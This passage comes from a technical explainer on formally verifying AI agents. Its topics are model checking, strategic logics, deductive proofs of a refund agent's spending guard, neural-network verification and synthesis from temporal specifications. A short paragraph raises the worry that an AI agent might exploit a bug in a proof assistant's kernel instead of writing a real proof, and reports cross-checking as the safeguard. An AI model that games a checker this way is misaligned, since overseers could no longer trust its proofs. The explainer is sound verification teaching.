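Loops can cause numerical errors. With unlimited attempts, x = 0.01 + 0.99x, so x = 1. Many tools find such values by starting from 0 and applying the equation repeatedly. If the tool stops when a round adds less than 0.001, it stops after 231 rounds with an answer of about 0.90. This understates the risk, so the tool could guarantee a lower risk than the true one. To avoid this, a tool can also compute an upper bound that falls towards the true value, or solve the equations exactly.

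### How much checking costs

The table below lists the worst-case complexities that Belardinelli gives, where m is the number of steps in the model and l is the number of subformulas in the requirement. ATL* extends ATL by allowing any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

| Logic | Cost of checking |
|---|---|
| CTL | Proportional to m · l |
| LTL | Proportional to m · 2ˡ |
| ATL, if agents see the whole state | Proportional to m · l |
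| ATL*, if agents see the whole state and remember everything | Doubly exponential |
| ATL, if agents see part of the state and remember nothing | Polynomial, given a solver for NP problems |
| ATL, if agents see part of the state and remember everything | No algorithm exists |

The original model has nine steps and the refund rule in CTL has six subformulas, so the check takes about 54 basic operations. An LTL formula with ten subformulas can multiply the work by 1,024, and one with twenty by about a million. Most requirements are short, which makes this growth less of a problem. A shop with a long list of LTL requirements can also check them one at a time, since a model satisfies "φ and ψ" exactly when it satisfies both. The total work is then the sum of the work for each check.

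The linear running time of ATL model checking is a little misleading, because m, the number of transitions, includes a separate one for every combination of the agents' actions. If ten agents have three actions each, every joint state has 59,049 combinations.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Belardinelli illustrates the problem of partial observation with a bank robber. A guard sets a vault's code to 0 or 1, and the robber has to try one without knowing which is correct. The ATL algorithm treats the two possible states separately and finds a choice that opens the vault in each, so it would report that the robber can force the vault open. But the robber cannot tell the states apart and has to make the same choice in both, so no strategy the robber can follow guarantees success.

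A strategy is uniform if it gives the same action wherever the agent's observations are the same. When strategies must be uniform, the agent's choice in one state fixes its choice in every other state where its observations are the same, so the algorithm can no longer build a strategy step by step. If the agents have no memory, there are only finitely many strategies. A tool can guess one, remove the steps it rules out, and check the rest of the model with the CTL algorithm. The problem is therefore in NP, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but may be hard to find. An agent with three actions and 20 distinguishable situations has about 3.5 billion such strategies.

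With perfect recall, an agent's action can depend on everything it has observed, so the number of strategies is infinite. The original paper on ATL announced that checking is then undecidable, citing unpublished work. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a written proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They translate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, into a finite game in which two agents play as a team against a third. The team can avoid an error state forever if and only if the Turing machine never halts.

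The game has finitely many states, so no single state can store an unlimited tape. The proof instead stores the tape across alternative histories. The opponent's choices create more and more possible histories, each representing one cell of the tape or a separator between two cells. Together, the histories of a certain length encode the whole tape at one moment of the computation.

The team has to pass information between neighbouring histories to move the machine's reading head one cell to the right. In the history for the current cell, agent 1 must play the machine's next instruction or the game enters the error state. Agent 1 cannot distinguish this history from the history for the neighbouring separator, so it must play the same instruction there. That puts the separator's history into a state where agent 2 has to repeat the instruction. Agent 2 cannot distinguish the separator from the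 next cell, so it repeats the instruction there too, which moves the head into that cell. An algorithm that could decide whether the team has a winning strategy could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

The proof requires two teammates who each see something that the other does not. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem becomes decidable again when observation is hierarchical, meaning the agents can be ranked so that each one sees at least as much as the next. A single refund agent trivially meets this condition, but two agents may not, for instance if one sees only identity documents and the other only payment records. A designer can restore the hierarchy by giving one of them access to both.

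### State explosion

A linear algorithm is little help if the model is enormous. Ten agents with five states each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states, and twenty have about 95 trillion. The combined graph in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has a node for each possible tuple of the agents' locations, and the full model also distinguishes the values of every variable and clock. One shared counter with 100 values could turn the ten agents' 9.8 million states into 977 million.

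If ten copies of the refund agent serve different customers and share nothing, the shop can check a single copy, which has five states, instead of building the joint model. It needs the joint model when the copies interact, for example if a customer can open two conversations about the same order and collect a refund in each.

**Symbolic sets.** A tool can describe a set of states by a formula instead of listing them. The statement "none of the ten agents is in s3" consists of ten short conditions but covers 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. The labelling algorithm is unchanged, except that it computes a formula for the predecessors of a whole set at once. Many tools store these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed decision trees. For a fixed order of the variables, two formulas true in the same states have the same diagram, so the tool can easily tell when the set has stopped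 changing. The size of a diagram can depend heavily on that order, and some sets have no small diagram in any order.

**Bounded checking.** Another approach is to search only for violations within k steps. The tool writes the question as one large formula:

Init(x₀) ∧ Step(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (Bad(x₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(xₖ))

A program called a SAT solver then searches for truth values that make the propositional formula true. Any solution is a counterexample. For the original refund agent, k = 1 is enough to find the counterexample s0, s3. If there is no solution, the model has no violation within k steps, but it may have a longer one. The absence of a solution proves safety only if k steps are enough to reach every reachable state. In the guarded refund model, two steps are enough.

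**Partial-order reduction** lets the tool explore just one order of independent steps when the requirement does not depend on their order. For example, if ten agents are each about to make one step that does not affect the others, they can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 joint states. Exploring one order visits only 11 of those states. The reduction is less useful when agents constantly read and change the same data, because few of their steps are then independent.

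**Symmetry.** If the ten agents are identical and the requirement does not single out any of them, only the number of agents in each state matters. This reduces the 9,765,625 joint states to 1,001 combinations. If one agent has special permissions, only the other nine remain interchangeable.

Strategic requirements make exhaustive checking harder. Penczek and Kurpiewski (2020), in *Automated Verification of Autonomous Agents*, distinguish explosions in the number of states, steps and strategies. Their tutorial covers reductions adapted to ATL with partial observation, as well as approximations. One useful approximation is to assume that the agents see everything and run the fast ATL algorithm. If a team cannot force an outcome even then, it cannot do so with less information. A positive answer, as for the bank robber, leaves open whether the team can force the outcome with the information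 it actually has.

### Model checkers for agents

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) checks belief-desire-intention programs, including those written in the agent language Gwendolen. It runs the program in a modified Java virtual machine that explores every possible execution. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will actually run, and does so in advance, so the checking doesn't slow the agent down in operation. Checking the code itself removes one common source of error, a hand-written model that differs from the program.

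One requirement that Luckcuck and colleagues suggest checking with AJPF is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this requirement even while it is in the wrong room.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used AJPF on a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot's navigation software plans routes with probabilistic methods, which can produce errors when sensor readings are noisy or the estimate of the robot's position is wrong. The team did not try to verify this software, but added a separate safety agent in Gwendolen whose only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A small program alerts the agent when the shortest distance measured by the laser scanner is below this threshold.

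The team wrote the requirement in structured English, and a tool called FRET translated it into temporal logic. AJPF then verified that the safety agent satisfies the requirement. The team separately verified the connection between the agent and the rest of the robot with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

The guarantee is narrow. Benjumea and colleagues do not verify sensor processing or message transmission between components. The rule also does not establish that a moving robot can stop within 5 cm, since its stopping distance depends on its speed and the floor. But the design keeps the model checker's task small, because the safety agent can override the navigation software, just as the guard code can override the refund agent's language model.

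MCMAS is a widely used model checker for systems of several agents with partial observation. In *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, Léveillé (2025) applied it to a game in which two agents on a grid of twelve squares have to mine a treasure together. They start in random positions and each can mine only once, so if one mines too early, neither can get the treasure. The variables in the model allow at most 1,152 combinations of values. MCMAS checks whether the pair can reach the treasure and take it, and returns a strategy if they can. Léveillé's tool turns these strategies into plans, which the agents used to get the treasure.

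But Léveillé's definition of truth is weaker than Belardinelli's, because it counts a formula as true even if an agent would need to take different actions in states it cannot tell apart. Under that definition, the robber can open the vault. Users of a strategic model checker under partial observation need to know whether it requires uniform strategies, because without that requirement a positive result may describe a strategy that no agent can follow.

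Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, criticise MCMAS for being hard to extend because its code ties the checking procedure to particular logics and models. Their own tool, VITAMIN, keeps the model, the logic and the checking method in separate modules. It can also guide users without training in formal methods through questions about the agents, states and actions. In the worked example, two agents with three actions share a model of four states, and VITAMIN confirms that together they can reach a particular state. The example demonstrates the interface but not how the tool performs on large systems, and Ferrando and Malvone deliberately give no benchmarks. In a later tutorial on the tool, *Don't Trust Your Agents, Verify Them*, Ferrando and Malvone (2026) still describe the practical use of strategic verification as limited, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling, rigid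 tools and the lack of a workflow connecting the different stages.

Bounded methods can now handle agents with real-time deadlines. In *SMT4STECTL*, Niewiadomski, Przychodzki and colleagues (2026) consider drones that must reach a target before a deadline, observe it for a minimum time and return before their fuel runs out. Their tool uses an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic, to search for a system that meets these requirements. They ran it for two to five drones on a PC with 16 GB of memory. Lengthening the formula increased running time, and especially memory use, more than adding locations and steps did. If the solver finds nothing, the tool reports only that no solution exists within the chosen bounds.

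These examples are small, but strategic logics have also been useful for larger systems. In *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) list applications to autonomous submarines, vehicles and manufacturing robots, as well as voting protocols and smart contracts. They consider it a weakness of current methods that each check applies to one fixed model.

Galimullin and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets two people, Anna and Brita, swap assets. In the original version, Anna can ensure that the swap takes place once both have deposited their assets. If the developers then let either of them reject the swap, Brita can prevent it, so the property no longer holds. Galimullin and colleagues want logics that can express that a property will still hold after an update, and tools that find an update with the desired effect. Until such tools exist,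 developers have to change the model and repeat the check after every relevant update. For a model as small as the refund agent's, they can do this automatically each time somebody edits the code.

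## Proving properties of programs and neural networks

Model checking works well for the refund agent because its model has only five states. Program code usually has too many states to explore, since a single 64-bit variable can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. Deductive verification uses logical rules to derive the requirement from the program text without exploring states, so one proof can cover every value of every variable.

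### Hoare triples

Tony Hoare introduced the standard notation in 1969. The triple

{P} C {Q}

means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The condition that C finishes is easy to overlook. A program that loops for ever satisfies every triple, so termination needs its own argument, usually a whole number that shrinks on each round of the loop and can't fall below zero.

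Each kind of program statement has a rule. The rule for assignment runs backwards:

{Q with e in place of x} x := e {Q}

The condition spent ≤ 200 is true after the assignment spent := spent + x if spent + x ≤ 200 was true before it. Proving that Q holds after "if b then C" whenever P holds before it requires two cases. If P and b are both true, Q must hold after C runs. If b is false, C does not run, so Q must follow directly from P and the fact that b is false.

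Loops need an invariant, a statement I that is true at the start and that every round preserves:

if {I ∧ b} C {I}, then {I} while b do C {I ∧ ¬b}

This is a form of induction, in which the verifier proves something about one round and draws a conclusion about any number of rounds. But somebody has to find the invariant first, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

### A spending guard

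Suppose the shop lets its agent pay out at most £200 a day. The language model requests a refund of x pounds, and a line of ordinary code decides whether to pay:

if spent + x ≤ 200 then spent := spent + x

The code pays x whenever the condition is true. The requirement is about money, while "spent" is only the program's record of it, so the proof needs a second variable, "paid", for the total that has actually left the account. With it, the guard becomes

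if spent + x ≤ 200 then (paid := paid + x; spent := spent + x)

The obvious candidate for an invariant is the requirement itself, paid ≤ 200. But a single step does not always preserve it. If paid were 190 and spent were 0, a request for £50 would pass and bring the total to £240. The program never gets into that state, but the proof has to rule it out, and paid ≤ 200 is too weak to do so. A stronger statement works:

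I: paid = spent ∧ spent ≤ 200

1. At the start of the day both variables are 0, so I is true.
2. If the guard's condition is true, the assignment rule demands that paid + x = spent + x and spent + x ≤ 200 before the payment. The first equation follows from paid = spent, and the second is the condition itself.
3. If the condition is false, nothing changes.

So I is true after any number of requests, and the total paid never exceeds £200. As with the refund rule, the proof holds however the language model chooses x.

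The proof assumes that the payment service pays exactly x. Suppose the agent has paid £200 and then requests a payment of −£100. The guard lowers "spent" to 100. If the payment service ignores negative amounts, the agent can pay another £100 and exceed the limit. The guard should therefore reject negative requests.

The proof also assumes that "spent" is an ordinary integer. An 8-bit variable holds only the numbers from 0 to 255, and larger sums wrap round, so 256 becomes 0. With £190 spent and a request for £70, the sum is 260, which the computer stores as 260 − 256 = 4. Since 4 ≤ 200, the guard allows the payment, and the shop has paid £260. Step 2 of the proof fails because paid + x is 260 but spent + x is 4. The guard will then let the agent pay another £196.

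The statement spent ≤ 200 remains true throughout. If the shop had written its requirement about the program's counter instead of the money, it would have a correct proof for the 8-bit program and would still lose the £60.

A larger variable does not solve the problem if the language model can request any amount. Suppose the program counts pence in 32 bits, with a limit of 20,000 and 19,000 already spent. A request for 4,294,950,000 pence, or nearly £43 million, passes the check because the sum wraps to 1,704. Tests with realistic refunds would never find this overflow. Rewriting the condition as x ≤ 200 − spent fixes it. As long as "spent" is between 0 and 200, the subtraction cannot wrap, and any non-negative x that passes keeps the new total within the limit.

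A verifier finds such an error only if its model of the program includes the computer's arithmetic. Andrews and Zhang (2026) included it in *Formalizing CPython*, where they had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions line by line from CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof assistant Lean. For example, the Lean copy of a function that counts the elements in a range of numbers uses addition and subtraction that wrap past 2⁶⁴, as in C. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026 the reviewers had accepted 4,071 functions, and Andrews and Zhang put the share of CPython covered at 16%. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

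Category Labs, a company that develops blockchain software, wanted a guarantee similar to that of the spending guard, that every transaction the system accepts can still pay its fee when the system executes it. Accounts hold a reserve for these fees, but the design sometimes lets users spend from it so that they can transfer their whole balance. That exception makes the property much less obvious than the £200 limit. Proving it for a model of the design took four person-weeks in July 2025.

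### Who checks the proof

The proof for the guard has three short cases. A program of ordinary size has thousands, and a person who checked them by hand would make mistakes. Many tools therefore apply Hoare's rules automatically and produce a list of logical statements, called verification conditions, that together imply the triple. For the guard, one of them is

paid = spent ∧ spent ≤ 200 ∧ spent + x ≤ 200 → paid + x = spent + x

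Automatic solvers can prove simple arithmetic like this. For harder statements, people or language models write proofs in a proof assistant. Combining the two has been difficult. According to a June presentation by Lean (2026), generating verification conditions inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far" in Rocq or Lean.

A proof assistant such as Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every step of every proof, so it does not matter how the proof was found. A language model can guess, and a wrong guess only wastes time because the kernel rejects it. Anyone relying on a theorem therefore has to trust the kernel and read the theorem's statement, including its definitions, but can skip the proof.

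Kernels can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that people found very few serious ones in Lean for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some users also began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent do this without being told to. The usual precaution is to check the same proof with several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. A public comparison now includes 36 such checkers for Lean.

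Breitner wrote con-leche, a formally verified checker for Lean proofs. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, which addresses doubts about Lean's logic as well as bugs in the checker's code. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November 2026.

### What proof costs

The historical benchmark is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. It took about 20 person-years, which is more work than most software projects would take on, although roughly nine of those years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

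AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The largest demonstration on software is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The work builds on fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries, so the entry points where test data enters each library already existed. The researchers turned each test into a theorem that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs,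 and Rocq's kernel checked them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the team proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks. Fuzzing could never have covered every possible input under 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. At the pace of the seL4 project, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the new work's achievement, because machine-written proofs can be longer than necessary and because the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the one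 Klein and colleagues proved, since an image decoder that never crashes can still produce the wrong image.

Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs could make the program write outside its allotted memory. A proof attempt tends to expose such bugs because it gets stuck where the theorem is false.

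The team also proved some stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The interpreter matched CPython on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and OpenNET reports that the remaining differences were known edge cases.

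The 239 theorems are about a model of a computer with a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, which has a simple instruction set. The computer runs one thread of a program that contains all its own library code. The theorems do not cover multiple threads, libraries that the program loads when it starts, faulty hardware, or any way of calling a library that the fuzz tests do not use.

A large advantage of proving properties of compiled code is that the proofs do not depend on the compiler. A proof about source code carries over to the running program only if the compiler translates correctly. One solution is to verify the compiler, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did in Rocq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts this work among the first major successes of software verification.

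However, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard library, as Anthropic acknowledges. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes how much harder verification is in that setting. The simple standard library in Anthropic's study compares two pieces of text using 14 RISC-V instructions with four jumps. The usual Linux library, glibc, selects a version of the comparison function optimised for the processor, and the one Leip and colleagues had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Even a small program can't avoid this code, because glibc runs it before the program's own code starts.

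The project started in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October the team had proved a theorem about a complete x86 program, from launch to exit. The theorem assumes a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It allows the program to crash during start-up, but guarantees that every run that gets past start-up ends as specified.

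### What these proofs reach in an agent

Most of an agent is ordinary software. The refund agent needs code to read uploaded documents, look up orders, call the payment service and enforce the £200 limit, and the methods above can be applied to all of it. Proving that the document reader never crashes helps security, because a customer could use a crash bug to take over the shop's server by uploading a file. Such a proof does not show that the reader extracts the right name from a passport.

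Developers already use proof assistants on software of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous events). Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs but does not yet show that the code is correct, because the proofs cover only the model and specification that the AI wrote. The software underneath can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in Lean's own runtime.

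A verifier could prove that the program running the language model multiplies its matrices correctly and never crashes. That would establish that the program computes the function the weights define, but not that this function gives sensible answers. A programmer chose each line of the spending guard for a reason, and the invariant records that reason. Training instead adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well and produces no such invariant, so verifying networks requires other techniques.

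### Bounding the output of a network

A typical property of a neural network N has the form

for every input x in the set X, the output N(x) is in the set Y

where simple inequalities define both sets. The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear parts. The most common one in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small network with two of them is

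y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. We want to prove that y ≤ 1.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output is between 0 and 1. The same goes for the second, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high. The two outputs can't both be positive, because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it bounds each ReLU separately.

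Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, meaning they never confirm a false property but fail to prove some true ones. They prove y ≤ 2 but cannot prove y ≤ 3/2, although it is also true. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that the network violates the property.

Splitting the problem recovers the lost information:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

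The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1. The bound is exact, since the inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1.

Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs by their lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because the inputs cancel. This method, called linear relaxation, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It can still fail. The expression ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ − x₂) is always 0, but linear relaxation only shows that it is at most 1/2.

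Branch and bound combines bounding with case splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole input set. If the bound is tight enough, it proves the property. Otherwise, the verifier searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds none, it splits the problem into two cases by the sign of one ReLU's input and repeats the procedure on each. Once every sign is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. The procedure therefore always ends for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

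It may take a very long time, though. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most combinations early in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. The reason is that ReLUs can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

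1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". Subtracting from 1 gives "not", and more ReLUs can combine the clauses and exclude fractional inputs. A fast verifier for all networks would thus also be a fast solver for satisfiability in propositional logic, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

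Researchers compare their tools for verifying neural networks every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon. In 2025, eight teams worked on 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional ones.

ACAS Xu, a long-standing verification benchmark, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest score. One property to verify is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. An aviation expert can judge whether this property is desirable, because each input is a physical quantity such as distance or speed.

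Image classifiers are larger, and their properties are more modest. The usual one is local robustness:

for every image x′ in which each pixel value differs from x by at most ε, N assigns x′ to the same class as x

One of the largest networks in the competition's collection is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its verification problems range from a change to one pixel to slight changes to all of them. Changing only a few pixels leaves most of the network's internal values nearly fixed, which makes the bounds much tighter. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a proof about VGG-16 that covers changes to only a few pixels is not evidence that verifiers can prove interesting properties of networks that large.

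For the refund agent, a verifier might prove that no tiny change to one forged passport would get it past the document checker. This would stop a forger who can alter each pixel only slightly, but not one who prints a better passport, because the image of that passport is outside the set X.

Controllers add a feedback loop, in which the network takes the state of a car or aircraft as input and outputs an action that changes the state, and so the network's next input. A verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then starts the next step from that set. Each set is a little too large, and the excess can grow from step to step until the set overlaps the unsafe region and the proof fails. The proofs therefore usually cover a short period and a small range of starting states.

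In the 2026 edition of a friendly competition for such systems, researchers applied four tools to 12 problems. In a standard example, a car's controller must
 stay a safe distance behind a braking car for five seconds, where a safe distance is at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the following car's current speed. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and others in these competitions also tend to have at most a few hundred neurons. The braking car that Akinwande and colleagues studied is harder because the input is a camera image, and they left almost a fifth of its starting states unresolved.

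Language models with published weights have reached about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. They also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The attention mechanism, for example, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and a straight line approximates a product poorly when both factors can vary widely. A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the excess in the bounds can accumulate as it does for a controller.

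The inputs are also a problem because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and prompts with similar meanings may share almost no tokens. Verifiers can instead work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. VNN-COMP includes small text classifiers that take embeddings as input, and the tools prove that every point in a box around some known sentences gets the same label. But most points in such a box do not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording of one of the known sentences may lie outside it.

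### Why "harmless" has no formula

Even with unlimited computing power, verification requires a definition of Y, the set of acceptable outputs. For the car, Y is defined by an inequality about distance, but for a language model that should be harmless, Y would have to contain exactly the harmless replies, and nobody knows how to define that set.

One obstacle is that harm depends on more than the text. "Your refund is on its way" is harmless if the shop has sent the money, but harmful if no money arrives and the customer has cancelled a complaint because of the message. The prompt and the reply can be identical in both cases, so no formula about the network's inputs and outputs can distinguish them. The specification would need a model of the shop's accounts, and for other kinds of harm a model of the customer's health, plans or state of mind.

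A ban on certain words can be written as a formula, but a harmful reply can avoid every word on the list. Another option is to train a second network C to score replies for harm and require C(N(x)) < 0.5 for every input x, where N is the language model. This property is precise, and for small enough networks a verifier could try to prove it. However, the proof would only show that C scores every reply below 0.5, so N could satisfy the property and still produce harmful replies that C wrongly scores as harmless.

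## Synthesising an agent from its requirements

Unlike verification, which needs an agent to examine, synthesis starts from the requirements alone. It produces either an agent that meets them or evidence that no agent can. Church stated the problem for circuits in 1957, asking for a method that turns a requirement into a circuit satisfying it or determines that no such circuit exists (quoted in Thomas, 2007, *Constructing Winning Strategies in Infinite Games*).

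### Church's problem as a game

Robert McNaughton was the first to observe that the synthesis problem is equivalent to a game, according to *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007). The environment and the system play infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment sets its variables and then the system sets its own. The system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification φ; otherwise the environment wins. A specification is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy.

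Büchi and Landweber proved in 1969 that one of the two players always has a winning strategy, that a finite machine can carry it out, and that an algorithm can compute it. This is useful even if a specification is unrealizable, because a tool can then print a single environment strategy that defeats every possible agent. For the shop, that would be a script for a customer whom no agent can serve as required.

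### From formula to strategy

The standard method for LTL has four steps:

1. The tool translates φ into a Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy φ. (A model checker does the same with ¬φ.)
2. It makes the automaton deterministic, so that each label leads to exactly one next state.
3. It splits every step of the automaton into a move by the environment and a move by the system. The automaton's states become positions in a game, and its acceptance condition becomes the rule for winning.
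4. It computes the winning region, which is the set of positions from which the system can win whatever the environment does. If the starting position is in the region, φ is realizable, and the tool stores one winning move for each position.

The second step is the hard one because an ordinary Büchi automaton may guess, for instance when to start watching for a violation. A model checker can search for the right guess because it can look at the whole run. In a game, the automaton would have to guess before the environment's next move, and the right guess may depend on that move. McNaughton proved in 1966 that determinisation is always possible, and *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* describes this proof as the crucial ingredient of Büchi and Landweber's solution. The deterministic automaton usually needs a more complicated acceptance condition. One common choice, the parity condition,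 gives each state a number and accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The winner of a parity game needs to know only the current position, so a complete strategy can be a list with one move per position, which is a finite machine.

The fourth step uses the same loops as ATL model checking. For a safety rule, the loop shrinks a set of positions until the system can always stay inside it. For a goal, the loop grows the set instead. More complicated winning conditions need nested loops.

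### The refund agent, synthesised

This example uses the original model, in which the agent can issue a refund at any time, and the shop's first two requirements, G(refunded → verified) and F(refunded ∨ closed). The customer is again the second player. The loop for the safety rule removes the refund move from s0. The loop for the goal starts with s2 (refunded after verification) and s4 (closed). Its first round adds s1 and also s0, because the agent can get from s0 to s4 in one step by closing the request, so the stored move for s0 is "close".

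The synthesised agent closes every request immediately. It satisfies both formulas because it never pays an unverified customer and every request ends. A programmer given the same two requirements would probably not write this agent, because a programmer knows that a refund desk is meant to pay refunds.

The shop can add the rule that the agent may close a request only after a failed check. This requires a new label and a new state for customers whose check has failed. The formula is

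¬closed W failed

The automaton for this formula has to remember whether a check has failed, since a closed request looks the same either way. The tool combines the automaton's memory with the states of the model and solves the game again:

| Position | Moves that break no safety rule | Round in which the loop adds it | Stored move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded after verification, or closed after a failed check | Wait | 0 (goal) | Wait |
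| Verified, no failed check | Refund | 1 | Refund |
| Check failed, not yet verified | Ask, close | 1 | Close |
| Verified after an earlier failure | Refund, close | 1 | Either |
| Start | Ask | 2 | Ask |

The new agent asks for identification, refunds if the check passes and closes the request if it fails. This is probably close to what the shop wanted, but the fourth row shows that the specification still has a gap. All three formulas would also be satisfied by an agent that gives customers a second chance after a failed check and then closes the request of everyone who passes. The tool happened to avoid this because it stored the quickest way to finish.

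### When no agent can comply

Suppose the shop wants every customer to get a refund, so it requires F refunded as well as the safety rule. The goal is now s2 alone. The loop adds the verified positions and then stops, because asking for identification can always lead to another failed check. The starting position stays outside the winning region, so the specification is unrealizable. The environment wins by showing invalid credentials every time.

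Rules written for people can conflict in the same way. In an example from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, one Singapore driving handbook advises drivers to keep a metre away from a parked car, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked in a narrow lane, a self-driving car cannot pass it without breaking one of these rules. The self-driving car could obey both by waiting forever, so the rules conflict only if the specification also requires it to reach its destination.

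The shop can restore realizability by assuming that customers eventually give valid credentials:

F verified → F refunded

An agent that asks until a check passes and then pays satisfies this formula, but so does the agent that closes every request at once. A customer whom nobody asks for identification never becomes verified, so the assumption is false and the implication is true. It gets worse if the shop puts the safety rule behind the assumption as well:

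F verified → (G(refunded → verified) ∧ F refunded)

An agent that refunds every customer without verifying them now also meets the specification, because in the model a customer who has received an unverified refund never becomes verified afterwards.

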